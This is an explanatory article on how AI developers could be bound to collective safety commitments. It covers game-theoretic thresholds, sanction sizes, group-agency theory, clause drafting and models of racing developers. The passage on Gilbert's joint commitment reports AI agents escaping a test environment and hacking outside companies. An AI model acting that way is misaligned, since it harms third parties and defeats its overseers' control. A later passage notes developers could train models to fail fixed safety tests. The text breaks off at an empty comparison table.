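# How AI developers and consortia make and enforce binding collective safety commitments

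## What it means for AI developers to be bound as a group

In a collective commitment, several AI developers promise one another, a shared body or a government that they will act together on safety. They may agree to test their models for the same dangers, to tell one another about security flaws, or to stop training a model once it reaches a stated danger level. The most important promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of these promises have been voluntary, and a developer can usually abandon them with few consequences.

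Safety work takes time and money, so a developer that does it while its rivals do not may lose customers and investors to them. A company can therefore want the whole industry to be more careful and still refuse to go first. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026, a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others, acknowledged that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". American companies and officials also fear that a slowdown in the United States alone would hand the lead to China, so any proposal for a group raises the question of who belongs to it.

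Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Some developers may face a milder problem, in which they would gladly be careful if they could be sure the others would be too. In either case, developers who have only each other's promises can't be sure what the others will do.

### Binding, enforcement and reputation

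A commitment is binding when a member cannot drop or ignore it without facing a penalty or obstacle that someone else imposes. If a developer merely resolves to be careful, only its own reluctance stops it from abandoning that resolution when it becomes inconvenient.

Outside force of this kind has four main sources. The most familiar is law, which lets the parties to a contract sue and lets a regulator fine a developer that breaks a statute. Organisational authority is the power to give orders or apply rules inside a body, as when a chief executive stops a training run or an association suspends a member under its charter. Commercial dependence lets others withhold something a developer needs, such as cloud computing, insurance or a large customer's business. Under technical control, someone else holds a physical or cryptographic means of stopping the action, such as one of several keys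 needed to copy a model out of a data centre. Fines and lost contracts usually come after the breach, and a rich developer may decide to accept them, whereas technical control prevents the breach for as long as the mechanism works.

Reputation is weaker than any of these. A developer that breaks a public promise may lose goodwill, but nobody is responsible for imposing that loss, and it depends on whether journalists notice and customers care. A commitment that rests on reputation alone is not binding in this sense. A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes for a breach. Publicity can serve as one when a body with the authority to judge its members publishes a finding against one of them. Heavier sanctions include expulsion, loss of market access, damages and fines.

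To enforce a commitment, someone has to find out what a member did, decide whether it broke its promise, and impose the consequence. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a similar test to compare six ways of governing AI. Under this test, which comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an organisation is accountable when others can observe its conduct, require it to justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if its performance is unsatisfactory. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation of AI medical devices meets all three conditions. The FDA reviews the evidence before a device goes on sale, maintains a public database of adverse events, and can withdraw permission to sell the device. Rost calls frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one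 analyst's judgement, but it is hard to name anyone whose power over a developer under a voluntary pledge matches the FDA's power over a device maker.

### Corporate actors and plural bodies

Whether anyone can impose a penalty depends a good deal on the kind of body the developers belong to. A corporate actor, such as OpenAI or Google, is an organisation with a chain of command, and those at the top can make decisions for everyone inside it and give them orders. A plural body is a group whose members keep their own decision-making authority and act together only as far as each agrees. A hybrid body is a decentralised organisation with standing rules and staff, but it can impose some decisions on members who disagree.

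The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished collective from corporate actors in *Games Real Actors Play* (1997). The book also treats unilateral action, negotiated agreement, majority vote and hierarchical direction as separate ways of reaching a decision. *Masses, Crowds, Communities, Movements* (Dolata and Schrape, 2014) built on his work to separate online crowds and movements from companies. In this scheme, a collective actor depends on its participants' contributions, follows their preferences, and decides by consensus, negotiation or voting. A corporate actor is more stable, has its own resources and a formal hierarchy, and can pursue a strategy regardless of its individual members' preferences. Both differ from a crowd, whose members behave alike but cannot decide together. Ten developers that publish similar safety policies in the same year because their customers have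 begun to ask for them are a crowd in this sense.

Scholars disagree about what counts as a "corporate actor". Flam (1990), in *Corporate Actors*, reviewed definitions broad enough to include a neighbourhood bakery. Her own definition counts trade unions and employers' organisations as complete examples because they have a constitution, members, and interests they pursue independently of those members. The narrower sense is more useful for AI developers because it distinguishes a company from any association it joins.

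In *Group Actors*, Gehring and Marx (2023) raise the deeper objection that Scharpf's typology lacks a theory of collective actors. It sorts groups into types without explaining how a group with no one in charge comes to act as one. Philosophers have worked on that question for decades, and their answers have different implications for what a joint promise can do.

### When a group counts as an agent

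Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) gives one account of what makes a group an agent, and Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives a shorter version. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about how they are organised settles what they would do if there were a life raft on the sand, or if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has standing procedures that settle such questions. Developers that sign a single statement are in much the same position as the strangers on the beach. If a danger arises that the statement does not cover, they have no way of deciding as a group what their promise requires.

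On this account, a group becomes an agent when its members go along with a single voice that determines what the group wants and believes. The voice can belong to one person, as Thomas Hobbes proposed in the seventeenth century, or the members can construct it through a procedure. Simple majority voting can commit the group to inconsistent positions, so the procedure needs some check on the overall result. Pettit has doubts about one-man rule, because a group under a dictator might be better described as a single person with many helpers. On this view, hierarchy is not what makes a group an agent, although it makes giving orders easy.

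Pettit then explains how a group can commit itself. Someone who reports an intention and fails to act on it can say that he misread his own mind or that he changed it. A group cannot use the first excuse, because whatever its authorised voice declares is what the group intends. When it pledges, it also gives up the excuse of having changed its mind, which it can reasonably do if it expects a large enough reward from others' confidence. Part of that reward is a reputation for keeping its word, but this may not hold a developer to its pledge when it sees a great advantage in defecting. Pettit adds that groups also make commitments as legal persons, which can sue and be sued, and the penalty for breaking those commitments comes from outside the group.

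Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, requires much less. Two people who agree to dance already form a "plural subject", her term for any set of people with a joint commitment. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) starts with personal decisions. Someone who decides to have lunch at a particular café has a reason to go there, but can cancel the decision by changing her mind. A joint commitment arises when each party openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and they all know that this has happened. After that, no party can cancel it alone unless they had a special understanding that allowed it. Each party also has the standing to demand that the others conform and to rebuke them if they do not.

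In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. By Axios's account, OpenAI made that decision alone about its own work, and it needed no rival's consent to resume. If several developers had agreed to pause together, each would have owed the others an explanation for restarting early. But whether developers owe one another anything depends on the form of the promise. Developers that sign identical texts addressed to a government may each have made a promise only to the government, in which case a rival has no more standing to complain than any member of the public. A release clause, which frees a party under stated conditions, is the sort of special understanding that Gilbert allows for.

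Gilbert treats a commitment as a normative constraint. A party that breaks it wrongs the others and may be rebuked, but their standing to rebuke does not give them power to punish, so the party may suffer nothing further. Pettit notes that he uses "commitment" in the game theorist's sense, in which a player commits by putting a stake at risk. To bind AI developers in the sense that matters, a commitment needs such a stake, held by someone other than the developer.

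Scholars also disagree about whether a group must be independent of its members to count as an agent. For List and Pettit, a group agent has beliefs and aims that cannot be inferred directly from those of its members. Gehring and Marx require some autonomy in decisions and some resources to act with. In *Are international organizations agents in their own right?*, Cupać (2025) uses Gilbert's theory to reject the demand for independence. She examines the United Nations Security Council, whose members often pursue conflicting interests but draft every resolution with the Council itself as the subject that decides, demands or condemns. In 2,431 resolutions, she found 146 different verbs describing what the Council does. She argues that the members' joint commitment to speak as the Council is enough to make it an agent, whether or not their private preferences agree.

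A joint safety pledge among AI companies would probably pass Gilbert's test and fail the other two. Her theory is therefore the most inclusive of the three about who has made a promise to whom, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can hold a company to that promise.

### Organisations whose members are organisations

All these theories begin with individual people, but the members of a group of AI developers are companies. In *Organizations and meta-organizations*, Ahrne and Brunsson (2005) argued that having organisations as members changes how a group works. They call such a group a meta-organisation. Examples include the European Union, the World Trade Organization, the football federation FIFA and ordinary trade associations.

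*Meta-Organizations* (Berkowitz, Brunsson and colleagues, 2022) restates the theory of meta-organisations, which are organisations whose members are themselves organisations. A meta-organisation is cheap to found because its members have far more money than the founding costs. For the same reason, it stays dependent on them, especially the richest. Most meta-organisations are associations that members join and leave as they choose. A meta-organisation and its members also compete for autonomy, since each needs some freedom to make its own decisions. Disputes are hard to settle because an argument may persuade a company's representative but not the company, equal votes look odd among members of very unequal size, and expelling a troublesome large member can make the organisation irrelevant. Meta-organisations therefore tend to produce standards and other soft rules for their members.

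That is only a tendency. In the theory, as Cropper and Bor summarise it in *(Un)bounding the Meta-Organization*, these bodies have a centre of authority and ways to monitor and sanction members, like any other formal organisation. Each association has to be checked to see whether it has these features and how strong they are.

### Five questions for classifying a body

Berkowitz and colleagues name five things that an organisation decides: membership, rules, hierarchy, monitoring and sanctions. With small changes, these become five questions to ask about an organisation that promises to hold AI developers to commitments.

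The staff who draft a group's documents and speak to the press often do not make its decisions. Berkowitz and colleagues warn against treating the secretariat as the organisation and the members as outside it, since the members may hold all the votes.

Hybrid and plural bodies differ in whether a decision binds the members who voted against it. If a member that loses a vote can carry on as before, the body has only coordinated the members who were willing to comply.

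Members may monitor compliance by reporting on themselves or on one another, or they may let an outsider monitor them. If members report only on themselves, the group will learn of few breaches.

Who can punish, and with what? A power to expel matters only if membership is worth something to the member.

The rules for leaving limit the group's other powers over its members. A member that can resign overnight and owe nothing afterward will not pay a penalty that exceeds the value of staying.

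| Question | Company | Joint pledge | Trade association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The board and chief executive, for everyone inside | Each signatory, for itself | Members' representatives; staff on routine matters |
| Does a decision bind those who voted against it? | Yes, including outvoted directors | No; a developer that disagrees does not sign | Usually on fees and internal rules, seldom on members' own products |
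| Who monitors? | Managers and auditors | Each signatory, plus any outsider who takes an interest | Staff, mostly from what members tell them |
| Who can punish? | Managers, by discipline or dismissal | Nobody in the group | The association, by suspension or expulsion |
| How does a member leave? | An employee resigns; a department cannot | By announcement, or by quietly ceasing to comply | By giving notice; it keeps its staff and models |

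These are typical cases, and a particular charter or contract can change any of the answers. The company looks strongest in every row, but its powers apply only within the company. It can bind its engineers to a safety rule, and the leaders who made the rule can withdraw it. Where other developers are concerned, a company acting alone can change its mind whenever it likes, as Gilbert's diner can about the café.

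### How a body without a hierarchy can bind its members

A group's power to bind its members depends on what they have handed over to it, while decentralisation describes where authority sits from day to day. The more decentralised groups in the table are therefore not necessarily weaker. Gehring and Marx take up the American sociologist James Coleman's explanation of how members create a body that can act in its own right, which is by pooling resources and agreeing on rules for using them. Members transfer the right to use the resources, regardless of who physically holds them.

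Suppose five developers each promise to spend ten million dollars a year on testing for dangerous capabilities. Any of them can cut its budget the next year. If they instead pay the money into a common fund, and a committee of the five decides how to spend it, each developer loses the freedom to use its share alone. This is true even if the committee acts only by unanimous vote and no member has authority over another.

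Unanimity protects each member from decisions it dislikes, but it also lets any member block the use of what all of them have contributed. Coleman called this the dilemma of the organisation. A group can escape it by delegating decisions to a chair or secretariat, or by accepting majority votes, but the group will then sometimes use a member's contribution against that member's wishes.

The UN Security Council has more power to bind states than most international bodies do. It has no chief who can give orders to its members, and Cupać describes it as a political arena without a consistent administrative core. But a sufficient majority can adopt a decision that every UN member state must carry out, including those that voted against it. The five permanent members are the exception, since each can veto a resolution. Leading AI developers might well ask for a similar veto as a condition of joining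 a body with real powers, and a body that agreed could then bind every member except the companies it most needs to bind.

Pooling a resource also binds members only in activities that depend on that resource. A shared testing fund, for example, doesn't stop a member from training a dangerous model on its own chips. To bind a developer on training or release, the group has to control something that training or release depends on, such as a legal permission, a key, a supply of computing power, or a certificate that customers insist on seeing. It can also control the authoritative interpretation of technical or scientific knowledge, which Gehring and Marx count among the resources that members can transfer. The right to rule on whether a model has failed a safety test would be one such resource.

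Bodies can acquire such powers over time. Flam studied how decision-making rights move upwards in organisations that members created for themselves. Flam argues that members themselves often push for a stronger centre, and that a small leadership takes control less easily than scholars, following the sociologist Robert Michels, usually assume. In the 1970s, by contrast, Dutch trade union members pressed their leaders to drop out of national wage negotiations, and bargaining shifted to a lower level. A hybrid body that AI developers set up could likewise gain or lose authority, so the answers to the five questions about it hold only for a given date.

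### The main kinds of AI body

Several kinds of body already take part in AI safety commitments, or could do so:

- A frontier developer is a corporate actor, and it usually sets out its own rules in a safety framework, a published policy that states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given danger level.
- A joint pledge puts several developers' signatures under one text, sometimes with a government as the other party, as in the White House accord of September 2026.
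- An industry association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, gives competing developers a permanent staff and a place to work on safety together.
- A standards body writes technical or management rules by an agreed voting procedure, usually for voluntary use.
- A public testing institute, such as the one that the British government runs, evaluates frontier models before their release and has no developers as members.
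- An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer.
- A delegated self-regulator is an industry-run body to which the law gives power to make and enforce rules under a public agency's supervision, an arrangement better known from the securities business than from AI.

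## How strong enforcement must be for the agreement to hold

A commitment binds a developer only if the developer would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Game theory offers a way to calculate how large that loss must be, which depends mostly on how much the developer can gain before the others notice and respond.

### A repeated game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to test every model for dangerous capabilities before they train a larger one. Each year, each developer either complies or defects by skipping the tests. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

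| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the calculation because a breach today can end cooperation tomorrow. Assume that each developer complies until the other defects, and then defects for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. A developer that always complies earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A developer that defects earns 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). After multiplying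 both sums by 1 − *w*, compliance pays if

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction divides the extra profit from one year of defecting by the drop from that year's payoff to the payoff in the race that follows.

The weight reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will continue. A developer may value next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's but see only an even chance that the agreement will still matter by then. Its weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it defects. Very fast AI progress would lower the weight by reducing that chance, making the situation more like a game played once.

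Competition economists use the same method to work out when companies can keep prices high without an explicit cartel. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives a threshold of 0.5 for two identical sellers and 1 − 1/*n* for *n* sellers, so three sellers need a weight of 0.67 and five need 0.8. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the joint profit and can take more from the others by undercutting them. A safety agreement with many members has the same difficulty if one defector can win customers from all the others.

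### Lasting leads and late detection

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that B responds after a year and that A's advantage then disappears. But a model that A trained in breach of the agreement may help it build the next one, or win customers it then keeps. If A's lead lets it earn 2 a year in the race that follows, instead of 1, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 0.67. If A earns 3 a year in the race, it earns as much as it would by complying, so no weight below 1 will keep it in the agreement.

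Late detection has a similar effect. If B needs two years to discover the breach, A collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes *w*² ≥ 0.5, or *w* ≥ 0.71. The two problems also compound each other:

| Defector's yearly payoff once the race begins | Others respond after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2 (some lasting lead) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
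| 3 (lead as good as compliance) | never holds | never holds | never holds |

Even a weight above the threshold makes cooperation possible, not certain. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated games with a known chance of continuing after each round. Cooperation was more common where theory allowed it, but even there most players did not always cooperate. Experience also mattered a great deal. For one set of payoffs, the estimates imply that raising the chance of continuation from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts first-round cooperation from 20 to 81 percent among people playing their fifteenth repeated game, but only from 49 to 62 percent among beginners, who are the closer comparison for developers negotiating their first serious agreement.

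People also cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating alone, although the threshold formula does not include that payoff. This is partly because they doubted that the other player would cooperate. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against computerised opponents and the threshold was again 0.5, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at a continuation chance of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7, a much stronger response than in games between people. An agreement that only just meets the threshold is therefore risky to rely on.

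### How large a sanction must be

In the game above, the only penalty for a breach is the end of the agreement. A group that has a contract, a deposit or a regulator behind it can add another. As Ivaldi and colleagues put it for price agreements, retaliation has to be likely enough and costly enough to outweigh the short-term gain from cheating. For a company that goes by expected profit, the condition is:

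probability of detection × sanction ≥ gain from breach.

Suppose a breach would earn a developer $2 billion and the group catches four in ten such breaches. To deter the breach, the sanction must be at least $5 billion (2/0.4). If the group catches only one in ten, the sanction must be at least $20 billion. If a contract or statute caps the penalty at $1 billion, even certain detection will not deter this breach.

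The probability of detection has to cover every step from the first suspicion to a penalty that the developer actually pays. If inspectors notice eight in ten breaches but members vote to punish only half of those, the probability is 0.4. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of this probability, which overconfident managers may put lower.

In this calculation, the developer also keeps its 2 billion gain after it is caught. If the group can take the gain away, perhaps by keeping the model off the market, the developer profits only when it goes undetected, which happens six times in ten. Its expected gain falls to 1.2 billion, and a sanction of 3 billion is enough.

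*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development between two rival countries, in which each side punishes a secret advance by returning to the race. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, a country earns 2.5 from a pause that holds, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over keeping the pause, and being caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than succeeding, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, is enough to deter cheating. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time, so a group that wants to stop breaches, and not just make them unprofitable on average, needs much better monitoring.

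Members have to pay for that monitoring, and they will refuse if it costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's model, this condition becomes harder to meet over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to overtake the leader. A follower six months behind would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore fast enough in the first month but too slow by the twelfth. With the paper's figures, adequate monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

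If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Competing developers of similar strength are closer to this case than to the 12-month one.

The others must also be willing to carry out their threat to race. In the invented game they are, because a developer earns 0 if it keeps complying alone and 1 if it races. In a case Gan gives, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A sanction that doesn't require anyone to resume dangerous work, such as the loss of a deposit, avoids this problem.

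### When the problem is assurance

All of these calculations assume that a developer gains from a breach that goes unpunished. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argue that this need not be true. They leave open whether a race between AI developers creates a collective action problem, and how bad it would be. The first company to release a product does not always win, since later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The researchers think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

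The paper reduces the choice to one inequality. Let *p* be a developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will comply. The developer should comply if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both comply, *b* if it complies alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation becomes easier as trust (*p*) rises, as the shared gain (*a*) grows, and as complying alone becomes less costly (a higher *b*). It also becomes easier as either kind of defection pays less (a lower *c* or *d*).

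Suppose that lawsuits and wary customers cut the lone defector's payoff in the invented game from 5 to 2. A developer now does better by complying if its rival complies, but still does better by defecting if its rival defects. It will therefore comply if it thinks the chance of its rival complying is above 50 percent. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. If complying alone brought a loss of 2 instead of a payoff of 0, the developer would need to put that chance above 75 percent. Helping a member when others defect can therefore partly replace a sanction.

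Askell and colleagues add that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have the payoffs of a stag hunt, because future retaliation makes defecting less attractive. They also point out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but not the other way round. A group that is unsure which game it is in can therefore plan for a prisoner's dilemma, though it may end up with sanctions it does not need.

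There are reasons to plan for the harder case. The same paper concedes that liability and market pressure are probably weaker for AI than in other industries, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and outsiders bear much of the harm. Seven years later, the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories were still blaming competitive pressure.

In newer models, the kind of game depends on the level of danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that may destroy both their businesses. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper opens with two executives who described their position in roughly those terms at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google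 DeepMind thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Stopping requires trust, because if each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster strikes. Up to a point, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is fast enough.

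*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Only racing can last when the risk is low, racing cannot last when the risk is high, and either racing or a safe pace can last in between. If firms in this intermediate range can hide new models until release, the safe pace lasts only when hidden progress becomes known within a maximum delay.

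Both models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree. One that considers the risk small may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where it gains by continuing even if its rival stops. A rival that sees only a problem of assurance, where each firm would stop if it trusted the other to do the same, would then be mistaken to stop first.

### Promises that depend on others joining

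A developer that fears being the only one to comply can sign a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. In the assurance game above, an unconditional promise is worth making only if the rival is more likely than not to comply. With a conditional promise, both comply and earn 3 if the rival signs; otherwise the promise never takes effect and both earn 1, as they would have anyway. Signing is therefore better than refusing if there is any chance that the rival will sign.

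The condition removes the fear of being the only one to comply at the start, but not the temptation to defect later. With the original payoffs, a developer could sign, wait for the promise to take effect, and then defect for a payoff of 5, so the agreement would still need an expected sanction of at least 2. Even where nobody is tempted, the members need some evidence that the others have started to comply. A common starting date helps, since no one can then gain by waiting for others to start.

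The number of signatures required also matters. If an agreement among five developers takes effect only if all five sign, none can benefit from the others' restraint without signing, but any one of them can block the agreement or hold out for special terms. If four signatures are enough, the fifth developer may prefer to stay out while the others slow down.

### A model of three racing developers

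These small games cannot show how much safer a binding rule would make the world. Gan tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), which models a game between competing frontier developers, three in the main case. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The game covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

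Each developer tries to maximise the product of three things: the chance that no catastrophe happens, a discount for finishing later, and the value of its business plus its expected share of a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning the prize. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all of them, but each considers only the danger to itself.

Gan took most of the main targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40 percent. Computing power doubles every six months. The prize makes up half the industry's total value, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

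The central calculation concerns one more month of delay. A common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff accepts the month if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least the monthly discount rate, *r* = 0.25 percent. A developer racing against *N* − 1 others accepts it only if the cut is at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

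where *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds and *π* is the prize's share of industry value. With three developers, this comes to about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the figure for the common rule. These are the main results:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
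| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A rule that almost halts capability research for more than five years would be extremely hard to agree on. The rule in the last row is closer to something developers might sign, but it lowers risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69. The common rule would also need enforcement to hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

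In the main version of the model, adding developers makes each one race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. This version assumes that when all developers choose the same research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many there are. If each newcomer instead adds its own full hazard, individual developers may slow down as the group grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

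If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Their combined effort would fall to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule, without anyone imposing a limit. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race.

A rule that binds only one of the three developers achieves far less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, so about 73 percent of the common rule's benefit is lost. Gentler limits of 5 or 10 percent on a single developer lose about 70 percent of the benefit of applying the same limits to all three.

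Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent. The developers would race faster because the danger was lower, which would offset part of the reduction.

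All of these figures depend heavily on the inputs. The 75 percent is an assumption, and when Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the common rule reduces risk by 21 points instead of 69. Below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, but they do not cover a takeoff at full speed, so a higher figure is defensible. The 50 percent racing share is also an input, and Gan set the importance of a head start to match it.

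Delay helps in this model mainly because safety knowledge keeps growing while capabilities do not advance. One year of safety research cuts later danger by almost two-thirds. If safety research produced no knowledge, even the common rule would not slow development. In the model, each developer also keeps the same research share throughout, earns nothing from customers during the period, and faces no danger after it ends. The model gives stronger support for the conclusion that partial coverage wastes much of a rule's value than for any particular percentage.

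### Developers outside the agreement

Non-members weaken an agreement even if every member keeps its word. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that, in price agreements, members have less to lose from retaliation if a newcomer is going to take their profits anyway. In the invented game, suppose an outsider will reduce the payoff from mutual compliance from 3 to 2 starting next year, while the payoff from mutual defection stays at 1. A member that defects this year still gains 2 but now loses only 1 in each later year, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

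An outsider can also overtake the group. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign follower that is six months behind and never slows down. If the leading country's developers adopted the common rule of 0.06 percent, the follower would pass them after about 14 months. The best shared limit that keeps them ahead is 2.5 percent. Under that limit, the chance of catastrophe worldwide is 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if everyone races. More than half of the remaining danger comes from the follower.

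Some rules backfire. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leading country's models but raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. This happens because the ceiling slows the leaders late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous, and lets the unrestrained follower catch up.

The follower in this scenario initially gets 81 percent of its progress from what the leader has already discovered. Open publication, which effectively restrains members in the other model, would therefore also speed up anyone outside the agreement. Halving the rate at which discoveries reach the follower lets the leader safely pause for about three more months. If the leader pauses for that extra time, the worldwide probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent.

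## Writing the commitment so that a breach can be recognised

A sanction deters a developer only if whoever imposes it can establish that the developer broke its commitment. Vague wording makes this less likely, as does poor monitoring. If a developer can successfully dispute half the breaches that inspectors notice, the sanction must be twice as large to have the same deterrent effect. Clear wording requires no extra inspectors, but it is hard to negotiate because a developer that cannot foresee what its next models will do has good reason to want room for interpretation.

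### Eight points to settle

Two developers could sign a promise to "pause if a model becomes dangerous" in complete good faith and then disagree about almost every case. To prevent that, the drafters need to settle eight points:

- Who the promise covers. If it binds a company but not its subsidiaries or successors, the company can move the work to one of them.
- Which activity it covers. Training a model, using it inside the company and selling access to it are separate steps, and a ban on release leaves a developer free to use a dangerous model in-house.
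- What triggers the duty. A score on a named test or an amount of computing power will do, because an outsider can check it. "Dangerous" will not.
- What the developer must then do. "Pause" might mean ending a training run, or only delaying a product launch.
- By when. Without a date, a developer that has done nothing can always reply that it is still preparing.
- Who judges whether the developer has complied. If the answer is the developer itself, only very precise wording will stop it from finding in its own favour.
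- What evidence the developer owes. Most of the evidence of a breach sits on its own computers, and an accuser with no right to see it can seldom prove anything.
- What releases a party from the promise, such as a rival's failure to comply.

A more usable version of the promise might read like this, with invented numbers:

> If the evaluator named in this agreement finds that a party's model completes more than 20 of the 100 cyberattack tasks in Annex A, that party will stop training and using the model within 48 hours. It will give the evaluator its training records within seven days. It may resume when the evaluator certifies that the safeguards in Annex B work. A party may suspend its duties under this clause if the evaluator finds that another party has been in breach for 30 days.

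Almost any breach of this clause would be an observable fact, such as a training run that was still going on the third day. But because the clause specifies 100 particular tasks, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and within a year they may be too easy to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. The drafters can deal with this by letting the evaluator replace the tasks. The parties would then no longer know exactly what they have promised, although they would know who will decide it.

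Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether to set a speed limit or require drivers to take reasonable care. A requirement of reasonable care covers situations that no one foresaw, but it works only because courts apply it. An AI commitment can likewise be loosely worded if it has a strong judge, but the most prominent pledges have been loosely worded and have had no judge.

### Four pledges compared

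AI developers have signed four well-known collective texts since 2023. The Biden White House obtained the first from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more signed later. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four others joined afterwards. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026. The Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III, followed that December.

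| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
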